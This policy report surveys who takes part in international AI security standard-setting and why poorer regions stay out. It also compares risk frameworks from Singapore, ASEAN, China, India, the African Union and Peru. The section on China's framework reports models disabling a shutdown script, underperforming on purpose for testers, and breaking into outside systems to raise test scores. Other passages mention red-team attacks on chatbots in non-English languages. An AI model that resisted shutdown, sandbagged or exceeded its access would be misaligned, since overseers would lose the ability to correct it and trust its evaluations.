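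Rival groups are also recruiting members. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China proposed. They included Ethiopia, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and AI supply chains, had grown to 24 signatories by the end of June, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama.

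A government that had joined no initiatives in 2024 may therefore belong to two or three now. But these are mainly forums for diplomats and scientists. Engineers securing a chatbot will still get their controls from security catalogues and formal standards, and signing a declaration does not give a country a role in writing those.

### The ISO/IEC committee on AI

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, produced the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The committee's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 and 26, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Those 75 members were fewer than half of ISO's 173 national members, as counted in Digital Watch's *International Organization for Standardization*.

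Participating members must vote on the committee's business and can appoint experts to the working groups that write the drafts. Observing members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but they cannot vote on committee decisions. These decisions need a simple majority of the participating members that vote, according to the copy of the ISO/IEC directives that Metanorma hosts. Every national body, even one outside the committee, can vote on the near-final draft, but by then others have chosen the topics and written the clauses.

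According to the business plan, developing countries make up more than a third of the committee's national bodies. The plan does not name them, define "developing" or separate participants from observers. A third of the 75 national bodies is 25, and 26 are observers without a vote, so the share alone does not show how many developing countries can vote.

People from advanced economies held 15 of the 17 leadership posts in SC 42 and its working groups in November 2024, including three each from the United States and Japan (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). China led the working group on computational approaches, and a South African co-led the group on language technology. SC 42's American chair serves until the end of 2027, and the United States also provides the secretariat.

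Outside organisations can join as liaisons, and ISO's page for the committee listed 29 in June 2026. Eight are European by name, including the European Commission, the European Parliament and the European Trade Union Confederation. Some, such as UNESCO and Consumers International, work worldwide. None of the 29 is a regional body for Africa, Asia or Latin America.

### Who came to São Paulo

SC 42 belongs to a larger committee, JTC 1, which oversees ISO and IEC standards for information technology in general. JTC 1 met in São Paulo from 4 to 8 May 2026. The attendance list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) shows 25 participating members and one observer:

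| Region | National bodies present |
|---|---|
| Europe, without Russia | Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| North America | Canada, United States |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea |
| Africa | Nigeria, South Africa |
| Latin America | Brazil, Peru (observer) |
| South and Southeast Asia | India, Singapore |
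| Others | Australia, Russia, Saudi Arabia |

The European bodies in the first row, together with Canada and the United States, made up 14 of the 25 participating members. If they had all agreed, they could have won a simple-majority vote on their own, though Europeans and Americans often disagree, as they did over ISO/IEC 42001. Two African members could not have won such a vote even with the support of every other participating developing country.

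One meeting is a small sample, and attendance changes a good deal between meetings. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) recorded 30 national bodies at the previous meeting, in Chengdu, China, including Zimbabwe, Tanzania, Ecuador, Lebanon and Iran. None of those five attended the São Paulo meeting. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Ecuador attended in Chengdu but not on its own continent. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed Indonesia and Zimbabwe, but not Nigeria, at the May 2024 meeting in Darwin, Australia. Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Africa attended all three meetings.

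A member that misses a meeting can still have some say. After the São Paulo meeting, for example, JTC 1 planned to survey national bodies online about what future standards they wanted. But a body that attends one meeting in three has fewer chances to learn what others are planning and to find allies.

### The network of AI safety institutes

In late 2025, after talks in San Diego, the network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and that Britain had become coordinator. The membership has not changed since the network's launch in 2024. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a 2026 post by the British institute, AISI, lists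 ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's ten members cover more than ten countries because the EU's seat represents 27 states, including France, which also has its own seat. Kenya is the only one of Africa's 54 countries with a seat, and the African Union has none. India and China have AI safety institutes or agencies, as Dias points out, but neither belongs to the network, so creating an institute is not enough to get a seat.

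In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which is written for third-party evaluators and builds on a document from NIST in the United States. Members also published their own papers on open questions. AISI describes papers from Singapore, Canada and France but none from Kenya, which is also a member and may well have contributed to the joint guide.

### The initiatives side by side

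The table adds the counts from earlier sections. Each row uses the latest date for which there is a reliable count.

| Initiative | Date | Members counted | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | South and Southeast Asia | Gulf states and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven initiatives in the UN count | September 2024 | 75 countries in at least one | 6 | 8 | Part of 10 for all Asia and the Pacific | Part of the same 10 |
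| SC 42 | September 2025 | 75 national bodies | No breakdown | No breakdown | At least India and Singapore | At least China |
| JTC 1 meeting in São Paulo | May 2026 | 26 national bodies | Nigeria, South Africa | Brazil, Peru | India, Singapore | China, Saudi Arabia |
| CEN and CENELEC | 2026 | 34 national bodies with a vote | None | None | None | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | July 2026 | 10 members | Kenya | None | Singapore | None |
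| Seoul commitments | December 2025 | 20 companies | None | None | None | 3 Chinese, 2 Emirati |
| China's AI safety commitments | December 2024 | 17 companies | None | None | None | 17 Chinese |
| Frontier Model Forum | March 2026 | 6 companies | None | None | None | None |
| MOSAIC | June 2026 | 8 founding organisations | None | None | None | None |
| OWASP AI Exchange | November 2026 | 83 people, 65 with a known country | 2 in Nigeria | 1 in Brazil | 3 in India, 2 in Singapore | 1 in the United Arab Emirates |

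The columns can't be added together, because some count countries and others count companies or volunteers. The empty cells also have different meanings. CEN and CENELEC are European bodies, so Kenya, for example, would not be expected to have a vote. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts their AI committee at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, but adding experts would not change which countries can vote. The Frontier Model Forum is open in principle to any company with a frontier model, but few companies outside the United States and China have one. Neither reason explains why regions are missing among MOSAIC's founders, since organisations all over the world work on AI security.

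### Region by region

A few African countries take part in these initiatives, but many do not. Kenya is in the safety network, Nigeria and South Africa were in São Paulo, and two Nigerians reviewed the EU security standard for the AI Exchange. No African company signed the Seoul commitments. English is an official or widely used working language in every African country named in the network, the AI Exchange or the three JTC 1 lists. French-speaking and Arabic-speaking African countries appear in none of these, though some may be among SC 42's unnamed members.

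Brazil is the only Latin American country that appears regularly. No country in the region belongs to the safety network, and no company from the region is among the Seoul signatories, even though Brazilians are among the heaviest users of ChatGPT. Peru attended the JTC 1 meeting in São Paulo, and Ecuador attended the one in Chengdu. No Caribbean country appears in any of the named lists.

Almost all of South Asia's participation comes from India, which attended the JTC 1 meetings in Darwin, Chengdu and São Paulo, hosted an SC 42 meeting in Delhi and supplied three of the AI Exchange's contributors. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people, do not appear.

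Southeast Asia is represented mainly by Singapore, which is in the network, the AI Exchange and JTC 1. IMDA's *Participation in international standardisation*, a list from Singapore's media and technology regulator, confirms that Singapore is also a participating member of SC 42. But Singapore has less than one percent of the region's people, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classes it as an advanced economy. Indonesia, the region's largest country, attended the 2024 meeting in Darwin but not those in Chengdu and São Paulo. No Southeast Asian country that the IMF classes as developing appears in the named lists from 2026.

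The Pacific islands are the clearest absence, since none of them appears in the São Paulo list, the network, the company pledges or the AI Exchange. Regional totals tend to hide this, because the category "Asia and the Pacific" includes Japan, India and China, and some counts add Australia. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives the Pacific islands and Caribbean states as examples of one distinct type of country within the Global South. Grouping them together seems better than grouping either with its large neighbours.

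The Gulf states show that absence depends on more than geography. Two Emirati organisations signed at Seoul, more than from Africa, Latin America and South Asia combined. Saudi Arabia attended the São Paulo meeting, but not those in Darwin and Chengdu. Neither country belongs to the network of institutes. The Gulf states take part mostly through organisations that can afford to build large models, so their participation is weak evidence of how poorer countries fare.

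### China's uneven presence

China takes part in formal standards far more than in American-led industry groups. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, found that China had become the most active participant in ISO and IEC across all fields of standards, and that its leadership posts had increased five- to seventeenfold over a few decades. In SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, China's position is solid but not dominant, and it held one of the 17 leadership posts in 2024.

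The rules for joining explain much of the difference. China's national standards body can join an ISO committee without American companies' permission, and its vote counts as much as the American one. To join the Frontier Model Forum, a Chinese developer would have to convince six American competitors that it took safety seriously. The Forum's members also share information about threats, and they would probably hesitate to give it to a Chinese rival. MOSAIC began with an invitation-only meeting near Washington.

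Chinese companies may also see little need to join. They have their own industry alliance, through which 17 of them made safety commitments, and a large domestic market whose regulators they have to satisfy first. The lists do not show how many of them, if any, applied to American groups.

The separation is only partial. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and in October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a US-based industry group, announced that China's Ant Group had joined as a Gold Member. The foundation had gained more than 300 members in under a year, so one prominent Chinese member does not establish a trend, but it does show that an American-led group can admit a Chinese company.

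### A few countries for whole regions

Singapore, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil appear repeatedly. Tanner and colleagues report that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries when it hosted the G7 summit in June 2026. Nigeria and Singapore have members on a new UN-backed commission that brings together political leaders and technology executives.

Convenience is probably part of the explanation. An organiser who wants an African participant will look for a government with an AI office, English-speaking officials and some record at earlier meetings. Kenya has all three, and each invitation makes the next one more likely. The organiser may never notice a country without an AI office. This would explain why the number of seats can grow while the number of countries filling them hardly changes.

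Kenya is in the safety network but was not at the JTC 1 meetings in Darwin, Chengdu or São Paulo. Nigeria, which is not in the network, was at two of them. If Kenya's institute learned something useful about testing chatbots in African languages, the Nigerian delegates would not automatically hear of it.

A member based in Nairobi does not cover all of Africa. If a Kenyan engineer finds that attackers can get past a chatbot's safeguards in Swahili, banks in Tanzania will benefit too, because their customers speak it. She is much less likely to find an attack in Amharic or Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia and Nigeria respectively.

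## Why organisations from poorer regions stay out

An engineer in Addis Ababa who could find an attack in Amharic might stay out of an AI security project because, for example, her employer will not pay for her time, she was not invited, or she has never heard of it. The remedy depends on the reason, since a travel grant would not help someone whose employer sees no point in the work.

Dias's February 2026 brief for Partnership on AI describes most of the barriers. It draws on desk research, consultations with the organisation's working group and 20 interviews. Most of the working group's members work for American or European organisations, and the interviewees already worked in AI assurance. People who left the field or never entered it might give different reasons for not taking part.

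### Fees, travel and time

The budget below compares the costs for two bank engineers, one in Nairobi and one in Paris, who each follow the ISO/IEC committee on AI for a year. It assumes two week-long meetings, one in Europe and one in East Asia, and a fifth of each engineer's working time. The document prices are close to what the German standards body charges for two drafts. The other costs are assumed round numbers, including employment costs of 40,000 dollars a year in Nairobi and 110,000 in Paris. The budget excludes any fee that a national standards body charges its members.

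| Yearly cost in dollars | Nairobi | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 2,200 | 1,300 |
| Hotels and meals for 12 nights | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Visas | 300 | 0 |
| Two related documents | 450 | 450 |
| Working time | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | 13,350 | 26,150 |

The Nairobi engineer costs about half as much in total as her counterpart in Paris, but her bank has to spend more cash. Her expenses, excluding her time, equal 13 percent of what the bank spends to employ her, compared with 4 percent in Paris. If the standard took four years, as ISO/IEC 27090 did, the bank would spend about 53,000 dollars, and its competitors could then buy the finished text for a few hundred. A large technology company can justify the expense more easily, because a clause that suits its products may be worth millions.

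Remote meetings would cut the Nairobi bill by 37 percent and the Paris bill by 14 percent, but they would not reduce working time, the largest item in both budgets. They also require stable internet access, which Dias reports only 38 percent of Africans had in 2024. A bank's security engineer probably has it, but a small consumer group might not.

Fees and travel are only part of the reason organisations from poorer regions stay out. Contributors to the OWASP AI Exchange, an open catalogue of threats, pay nothing and can work from home, yet 78 percent of those whose country is known live in the United States or Europe.

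Governments are short of time too. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the G7, the UN, the OECD, ISO and others all compete for the same small group of officials who understand AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and a national standards body with three AI experts can follow only a few of them.

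One remedy is to fund participation. The EU does this for four organisations in European standardisation, with mixed results. The small-business organisation leads a working group, while the environmental one appears to stay out of technical discussions. Funding lets people attend, but they also need expertise and a reason to speak.

Another remedy is twinning, in which an experienced standards body helps a newer one take part. Dias similarly recommends that richer countries lend experts to train people in poorer ones, but gives no results for this. Whether the newer body still sends comments two years after the help ends would be a better measure of success than attendance at one meeting, since some national bodies come once and miss the next meeting.

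### English

Practitioners develop and carry out most AI assurance in English, which fewer than 20 percent of the world's people speak, according to Dias. Translating a finished standard helps people apply it but comes too late for them to change it. To influence the text, people who don't speak English would need translated drafts or interpreters while the committee was still working on it.

Translating tests is also slow. Dias describes how researchers adapted an American test of social bias for India. They checked the question templates by hand, removing, changing or adding some, and had people confirm that each was relevant to India. Before they could test any models, they also had to translate the templates into seven Indian languages by machine, have human translators check the results, and design new measures. Machine translation saved some work, but the team still needed people who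 knew both the languages and the prejudices.

### Founding meetings by invitation

The people at a founding meeting can set a group's purpose and membership rules before anyone else joins. This happened at MOSAIC, which coordinates AI security frameworks and had only American founders.

The network of AI safety institutes also began with selected members. The US commerce secretary launched it in May 2024, when Italy and Germany were potential members. In September, the US government confirmed that Kenya would be the last founding member instead. NIST announced the ten initial members that November, with the United States as chair. According to CSIS, Kenya had not yet said whether it would set up an institute. Kenya therefore joined before it had shown it could do the work, which suggests technical capacity was not the only criterion.

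CSIS recommended opening the network to other countries, partly because developing countries might notice risks that the founders had missed. But it suggested that applicants first prove they could contribute, and that members who invested more have a greater say. A small technical group can reasonably worry about losing much of its time to members who have nothing to add, but a country might need the network's methods and contacts to build the expertise it has to show. The network had admitted no new members by July 2026.

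### Computing power

Testing a model can require expensive hardware. Dias's main example is HELM, a Stanford University project that tested 30 language models for accuracy, bias and five other qualities. The researchers spent $38,001 on access to closed models. Running the open models took an estimated 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that run most AI, or more than two years on a single GPU.

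These HELM costs date from 2022, and both models and prices have changed a lot since then. The costs are also higher than most organisations would face, since a bank checking its own chatbot does not have to test 30 models. But renting hardware is still expensive. Dias found that, at Google's December 2025 prices, it cost from about 500 dollars a month for the weakest GPUs to 64,000 for the most powerful option.

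The law can add to the cost. Data protection laws limit how AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, moves personal data across borders, so it uses federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on local devices. Dias writes that removing names and other identifying details would protect privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost. That may be optimistic, since people can sometimes be identified from data without names.

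Countries can share the cost of testing. In 2025, agencies from eight countries and the EU tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They found that safeguards were weaker outside English and that automatically translated datasets were not good enough. Kenya got results in Swahili without having to test every language itself. But it was the only participant that Dias classes as a developing country, so few of the countries with the least hardware benefited directly.

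Lack of hardware is a weak explanation for why organisations from poorer regions are missing from committees, because an engineer can comment on a draft with an ordinary laptop. But her comment will carry more weight if she has run a test showing, for example, that an attack in Amharic gets past a model's safeguards in 40 percent of attempts, and such tests can require more computing power than a laptop has.

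### Little demand at home

One of Dias's interviewees said that in the Global South, mainly companies with international clients carry out AI assurance. Their interest comes from foreign rules, such as the EU's AI Act. Most developing countries have no law that requires AI assurance, and many of their policymakers see regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI. If a Nairobi bank's regulator and customers never ask about its chatbot's security, the bank's managers will struggle to justify spending $13,350 a year on a committee.

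Galdon Clavell and Magaard found the same problem when their organisation, Eticas, assessed thirteen AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The project teams willingly shared their code, data and documents. But a team that followed every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no better access to funding.

A law could create demand for AI assessments, but a legal requirement can fail even where there is capacity to meet it. Dias writes that Brazil's proposed AI bill would require risk and impact assessments for some systems and let regulators accredit the people who carry them out. New York has plenty of auditors and money, but few employers published the audit required by its law on hiring algorithms.

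### Emigration of specialists

Dias says that skilled people leave for better pay and careers in richer countries, but gives no figures for AI assurance. One interviewee said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and money to take on AI at all. Even rich governments lose specialists to companies. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress it was hard to recruit people to test AI models when they could easily earn more in the private sector. A ministry in Accra has to compete with those companies and with foreign governments.

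The usual remedy is training. AI Safety Asia, for example, has given Indonesian officials two-day and four-day courses on AI safety and governance. Such courses can help officials ask better questions, but they are too short to train auditors. Longer training might speed up emigration, since a recognised qualification makes it easier to find work abroad. International qualifications can also shut people out. Dias warns that overly demanding professional standards could put local assessors out of business, because many entered the field by unusual routes.

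Specialists who emigrate can sometimes still raise concerns from their home countries. A Kenyan engineer in London can point out that a draft framework ignores Swahili, though she may gradually lose touch with how Kenyan banks use AI. Keeping her in Nairobi would probably require steady, well-paid work there, which more training alone would not create.

### Fear of trade retaliation

Dias reports that the EU's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies, provoked strong diplomatic reactions, including threats of tariffs. Most developing countries are less able than the EU to resist such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. Dias infers that this could discourage their governments from requiring assurance.

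The inference is plausible, but Dias does not name a government that dropped a rule for this reason. The threats were also about binding laws, so sending an engineer to an ISO committee is unlikely to provoke a tariff. Fear of tariffs would reduce participation mainly indirectly, because companies have less reason to learn about the standards when their government avoids regulating AI.

Dias suggests that developing countries agree on common positions before they negotiate in bodies such as the UN and ISO. In 2025, the 11 BRICS countries, including Brazil, India, China and South Africa, issued a joint statement on AI governance that highlighted independent audits. Eleven countries are harder to threaten than one, but a joint statement does not commit any of them to passing a law.

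### Checking the budget comparison

Dias compares initial allocations for AI trust and safety in India (about $2 million) and Brazil (about $7 million) with much larger budgets for safety institutes in richer places, including $82 million for the US institute. The figures mix yearly budgets, multi-year plans and a funding request.

| Country | Figure in the brief | What it appears to be | Approximate yearly amount |
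|---|---|---|---|
| India | $2 million | Five-year allocation | $0.5 million |
| Brazil | $7 million | Planned centre in a five-year programme | $1.4 million |
| United States | $82 million | Budget request | $10 million |
| United Kingdom | $65 million | Yearly budget | $65 million |
| Canada | $36.5 million | Pledge with no stated period | Unknown |

The American figure of 82 million dollars is the least reliable, because Dias took it from a budget submission, which sets out what an agency wants from Congress. FedScoop reported that the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received 10 million dollars in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. A letter from House members (2026) also gives 10 million for the latest year, as part of 55 million for NIST's work on AI. IFP, a US think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at 15 million.

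The White House has asked to raise CAISI's budget to 27 million dollars in fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it will need close to 100 million dollars a year.

The Indian figure comes from the government's national AI programme, which allocated 204.6 million rupees (about 2.4 million dollars) to "Safe & Trusted AI" over five years, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), India's upper house of parliament. The Brazilian figure probably refers to the 40 million reais that Brazil's government planned for a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI.

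The American institute receives about 20 times as much per year as India's programme and 7 times as much as Brazil's centre. The brief's figures imply 41 times and 12 times, which overstates the gap with the United States. The gap between the United Kingdom and India is larger than the brief implies, because the British figure is a yearly budget and the Indian one covers five years.

How these countries divide their own AI spending may be more revealing. India allocated 0.2 percent of its AI programme to safety and trust. Brazil's national AI plan allocates 0.4 percent to regulation and governance as a whole, according to figures from MCTI, the country's science ministry. Neither country is simply too poor to pay for more. On the budget above, half a million dollars a year would pay for more than 30 engineers to follow a standards committee, though it would leave nothing for testing.

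Governments also do not always spend what they allocate. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut its estimate of the programme's total spending in 2025–26 from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion. More than 85 percent of the programme's subsidy for computing power went to building Indian generative models, so India evidently had money for AI and chose to spend most of it on building models.

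### Capacity or funded demand

Dias sees lack of capacity as the main obstacle, because countries need skills, hardware, data, time and money before they can assess AI systems well. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the gap is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They think people will learn to do audits if someone requires and pays for them.

They want development banks, aid agencies and philanthropies to create that demand. They estimate that these funders spend 350 to 600 million dollars a year on AI for development, most of it from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of those institutions makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. They propose that funders require evaluation, include its cost in each project's budget and commit to publication in the contract, before anyone knows the findings.

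Requiring AI audits has a precedent in medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors began refusing to publish the results of clinical trials that researchers had not registered, and registrations tripled within two years. But most trial researchers already had the skills and staff to fill in a registration form. Auditing a credit-scoring system takes much more expertise, so a similar rule might produce auditors more slowly, or lead to bad audits.

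The two sides overlap. Dias lists weak demand among the barriers and calls for outside funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that expertise is scarce. They also call state capacity "the binding constraint", but they are referring to problems such as a landslide warning that is useless because the state cannot get it to the village in time, not to a shortage of auditors. The sources are not fully independent, since Galdon Clavell and a colleague at Eticas, which sells audits, advised on Dias's brief.

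The two views do make different predictions:

| Policy | If capacity is the main obstacle | If funded demand is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Funders require and pay for audits but train nobody | Foreign firms do most of the work, or the audits are poor | Local auditors appear within a few years |
| Governments train auditors but nobody requires audits | The number of audits rises | Trainees emigrate or take other jobs |

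Eticas carried out thirteen assessments with a German aid programme, and they partly support the funding view. They show that a small team can assess systems in places with limited data and infrastructure if a funder wants it done. But Eticas did the work itself, with help from local experts, so the assessments do not show that demand creates local auditors. If every funder hired a firm like Eticas, the number of audits in Africa would rise sharply, but few more Africans might become auditors.

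The funding view seems to fit India and Brazil better, because both have many engineers and large AI budgets but gave safety a tiny share. The capacity view is more convincing for countries with few specialists and unreliable internet access, where even a well-paid contract might attract no local bids.

A development bank could test whether funding auditor training is necessary. It could require published audits for AI projects in a group of similar countries and pay for auditor training in half of them, chosen at random. After five years, it could count the audits in each country, check who carried them out, and have outside experts grade a sample. If local auditors did equally well in both halves, the training was probably unnecessary. The bank could also check how many auditors had joined a standards committee, since people who audit against a standard for a living have good reason to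 care what the next edition requires.

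## Frameworks written in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Governments and regional organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America also write AI frameworks of their own. The table lists six.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA | 2022, updated since | Voluntary |
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | 2024, expanded in 2025 | Voluntary |
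| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | September 2026 | Voluntary, but a basis for national standards |
| AI Governance Guidelines | India's IT ministry | November 2025 | Voluntary |
| Continental AI Strategy | African Union | July 2024 | Not binding on member states |
| Law 31814 and its regulation | Peru | 2023 and 2025 | Binding |

### Singapore's AI Verify

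AI Verify combines a checklist with free testing software. It is meant to help companies be more transparent about their AI systems, according to NIST (2025).

A lender in Singapore might use AI Verify to test a credit-scoring model. Staff first answer questions about how they manage the system, and attach evidence such as test records. They then run the software on the lender's own computers, so customers' data stays there. The software measures whether the model treats groups differently, how well it performs on altered input, and which facts about an applicant affect the score most. The report might show that the model wrongly rejects 12 percent of creditworthy women and 8 percent of creditworthy men. AI Verify has no pass mark for fairness, so the lender must decide whether a gap of four percentage points is acceptable.

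The original software could not test chatbots. Project Moonshot, which Singapore released in 2024, runs sets of test questions on language models and helps red teams attack them. Users can add their own questions, so a bank could try hostile instructions in Malay or Tamil.

Companies can keep their AI Verify reports private, which makes uptake hard to measure. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI. The American companies Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce were among the leading members of the AI Verify Foundation, which develops the tools, when it launched in 2023.

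### ASEAN's guide

ASEAN's guide sets out seven principles, such as fairness and transparency. It advises companies on internal oversight, how much to involve humans in decisions, how to run AI systems and how to communicate with customers. The guide draws heavily on Singapore's 2020 framework, which covers the same four areas. ASEAN officials sent a draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment.

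The guide is general because it has to suit countries as different as Singapore and Laos, and ASEAN does not check who follows it. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) credits ASEAN with policies for the region's 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for formal companies tend to miss. The guide's list of generative AI risks has no entry for these workers.

### China's framework

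TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards on AI under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It has published a new version of its safety framework every September since 2024. Research institutes and companies help write the framework. The acknowledgments of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

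TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three groups and pairs them with countermeasures:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and hardware.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI, misuse it or let it act for them.
- **Derivative risks** affect society more widely, and include AI escaping human control.

Users of the framework grade a risk by the system's purpose, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Presumably, a chatbot that gives one branch's opening hours would get a low grade, and an agent that moves money for millions of customers would get a high one.

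The newest material concerns AI agents. One passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. The break-ins closely resemble what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The framework treats such behaviour as a problem for testing as well as control, because an evaluation is worthless if the model performs badly on purpose.

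China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts an interview in which Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. They point out that TC260 drafted a plan of the necessary standards within four months of releasing version 1.0.

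Some of those standards now exist, including one on the safety of generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. A note accompanying an English translation of that standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), questions whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts. In July 2026 China began work on a mandatory standard for AI agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), an industry digest. This year's advice about agents may therefore become an obligation for companies in China within a few years, even if no insurer or large customer demands it.

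Checking is less advanced. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Both comments appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's national radio.

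### India, the African Union and Peru

India's guidelines come from a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. The committee advised against a new AI law for now because existing laws cover many harms. It recommended a national database of AI incidents and a method of assessing risk based on evidence of harm in India. The database could reveal problems that experts elsewhere would not think to list, if people report them.

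India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute works through universities and other partners rather than a single large laboratory. This suits its small budget but may make it harder to test frontier models quickly.

The African Union's strategy is more a plan for governments than a set of controls for companies. It covers skills, data, computing power and investment as well as risks, and the Union asks member states to write their own policies between 2025 and 2030. Cai and Guan put most of the Union's members in a "development-first" group of countries, which use AI policy mainly to serve development. That priority is understandable, since by their count all of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total.

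The African Union also wants African countries to control their own data and to build datasets that reflect African cultures. These aims address a cause of failure, since a model trained on little Swahili will probably serve Swahili speakers badly. But an engineer in Nairobi who needs to stop a chatbot from leaking account balances will find more practical help in the OWASP AI Exchange.

Peru arguably has the most developed framework in Latin America, because its law is in force and has a detailed regulation. Like the EU's AI Act, the regulation bans some uses and sets stricter duties for high-risk ones, such as credit scoring. The duties take effect in stages, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Brazil's Senate passed a more ambitious bill in December 2024, but Peru finished its rules first.

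### Three lists of risks compared

If the drafters' location affects which risks they notice, risk lists from different regions should differ. The table compares three such lists. NIST's Generative AI Profile (July 2024) lists 12 risks, and ASEAN's guidance on generative AI lists six. China's framework has many more entries, so the table shows how prominent each risk is in that framework.

| Risk | NIST | China, version 3.0 | ASEAN |
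|---|---|---|---|
| False output | One of 12 | First entry under model risks | Part of two of six |
| Bias | One of 12 | Its own entry, and part of several on data | One of six |
| Privacy | One of 12 | Two entries | One of six |
| Disinformation | One of 12 | A long-standing priority, with unlawful content | Part of two of six |
| Treating AI as human or depending on it | One of 12 | Part of an entry on robots | Part of one of six |
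| Copyright and lawful training data | One of 12 | An entry on the sources of training data | One of six |
| Attacks on AI systems | One of 12 | Many entries | A general principle, not one of the six |
| Environmental harm | One of 12 | Mentioned among wider effects | Not one of the six |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | One of 12 | Discussed in version 2.0 | Not one of the six |
| Models evading human control | No separate entry | An entry, a text box and a guiding principle | Not one of the six |
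| AI agents | No separate entry | Four entries and an appendix of about nine pages | Not one of the six |
| Robots | No separate entry | Four entries | Not one of the six |
| Foreign governments cutting off supplies | No separate entry | One entry | Not one of the six |

The first six risks appear in all three lists, though under different names and with different emphasis. ASEAN's six risks would be as familiar in the United States as in Southeast Asia. Only China's framework lists the last four separately.

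The order and length of entries are imperfect guides to their importance. NIST's profile lists weapons first only because the list is alphabetical. The length of China's appendix on agents is better evidence of importance, since it takes up nearly a fifth of the 48-page Chinese text. Application risks get about six pages in total, inherent risks three, and derivative risks two.

The lists can use similar words for different risks. NIST's "value chain" entry covers components from other companies that may be faulty or hard to trace, while China's entry on supply chains covers countries that use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. A Chinese bank might worry about both. It could test a component for flaws, but it could do little about an American export ban except find another supplier.

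China also gives more weight to what AI systems are allowed to say. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules. If a chatbot accurately described a political event that China bans people from discussing, that could count as a safety failure there and a success in the United States. More testing would not settle these differences, because they concern values.

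### What else could explain the differences

The comparison is the closest available to a natural experiment on whether it matters who drafts a list, but the lists also differ in age, scope and authorship.

Timing is probably the main reason for the differences on agents. NIST published its profile more than two years before version 3.0, when few companies used agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) is a fairer comparison because it came out about six weeks after the profile. It had no separate category for agents either, but it already warned that export restrictions could disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools, so timing does not explain the difference on supply.

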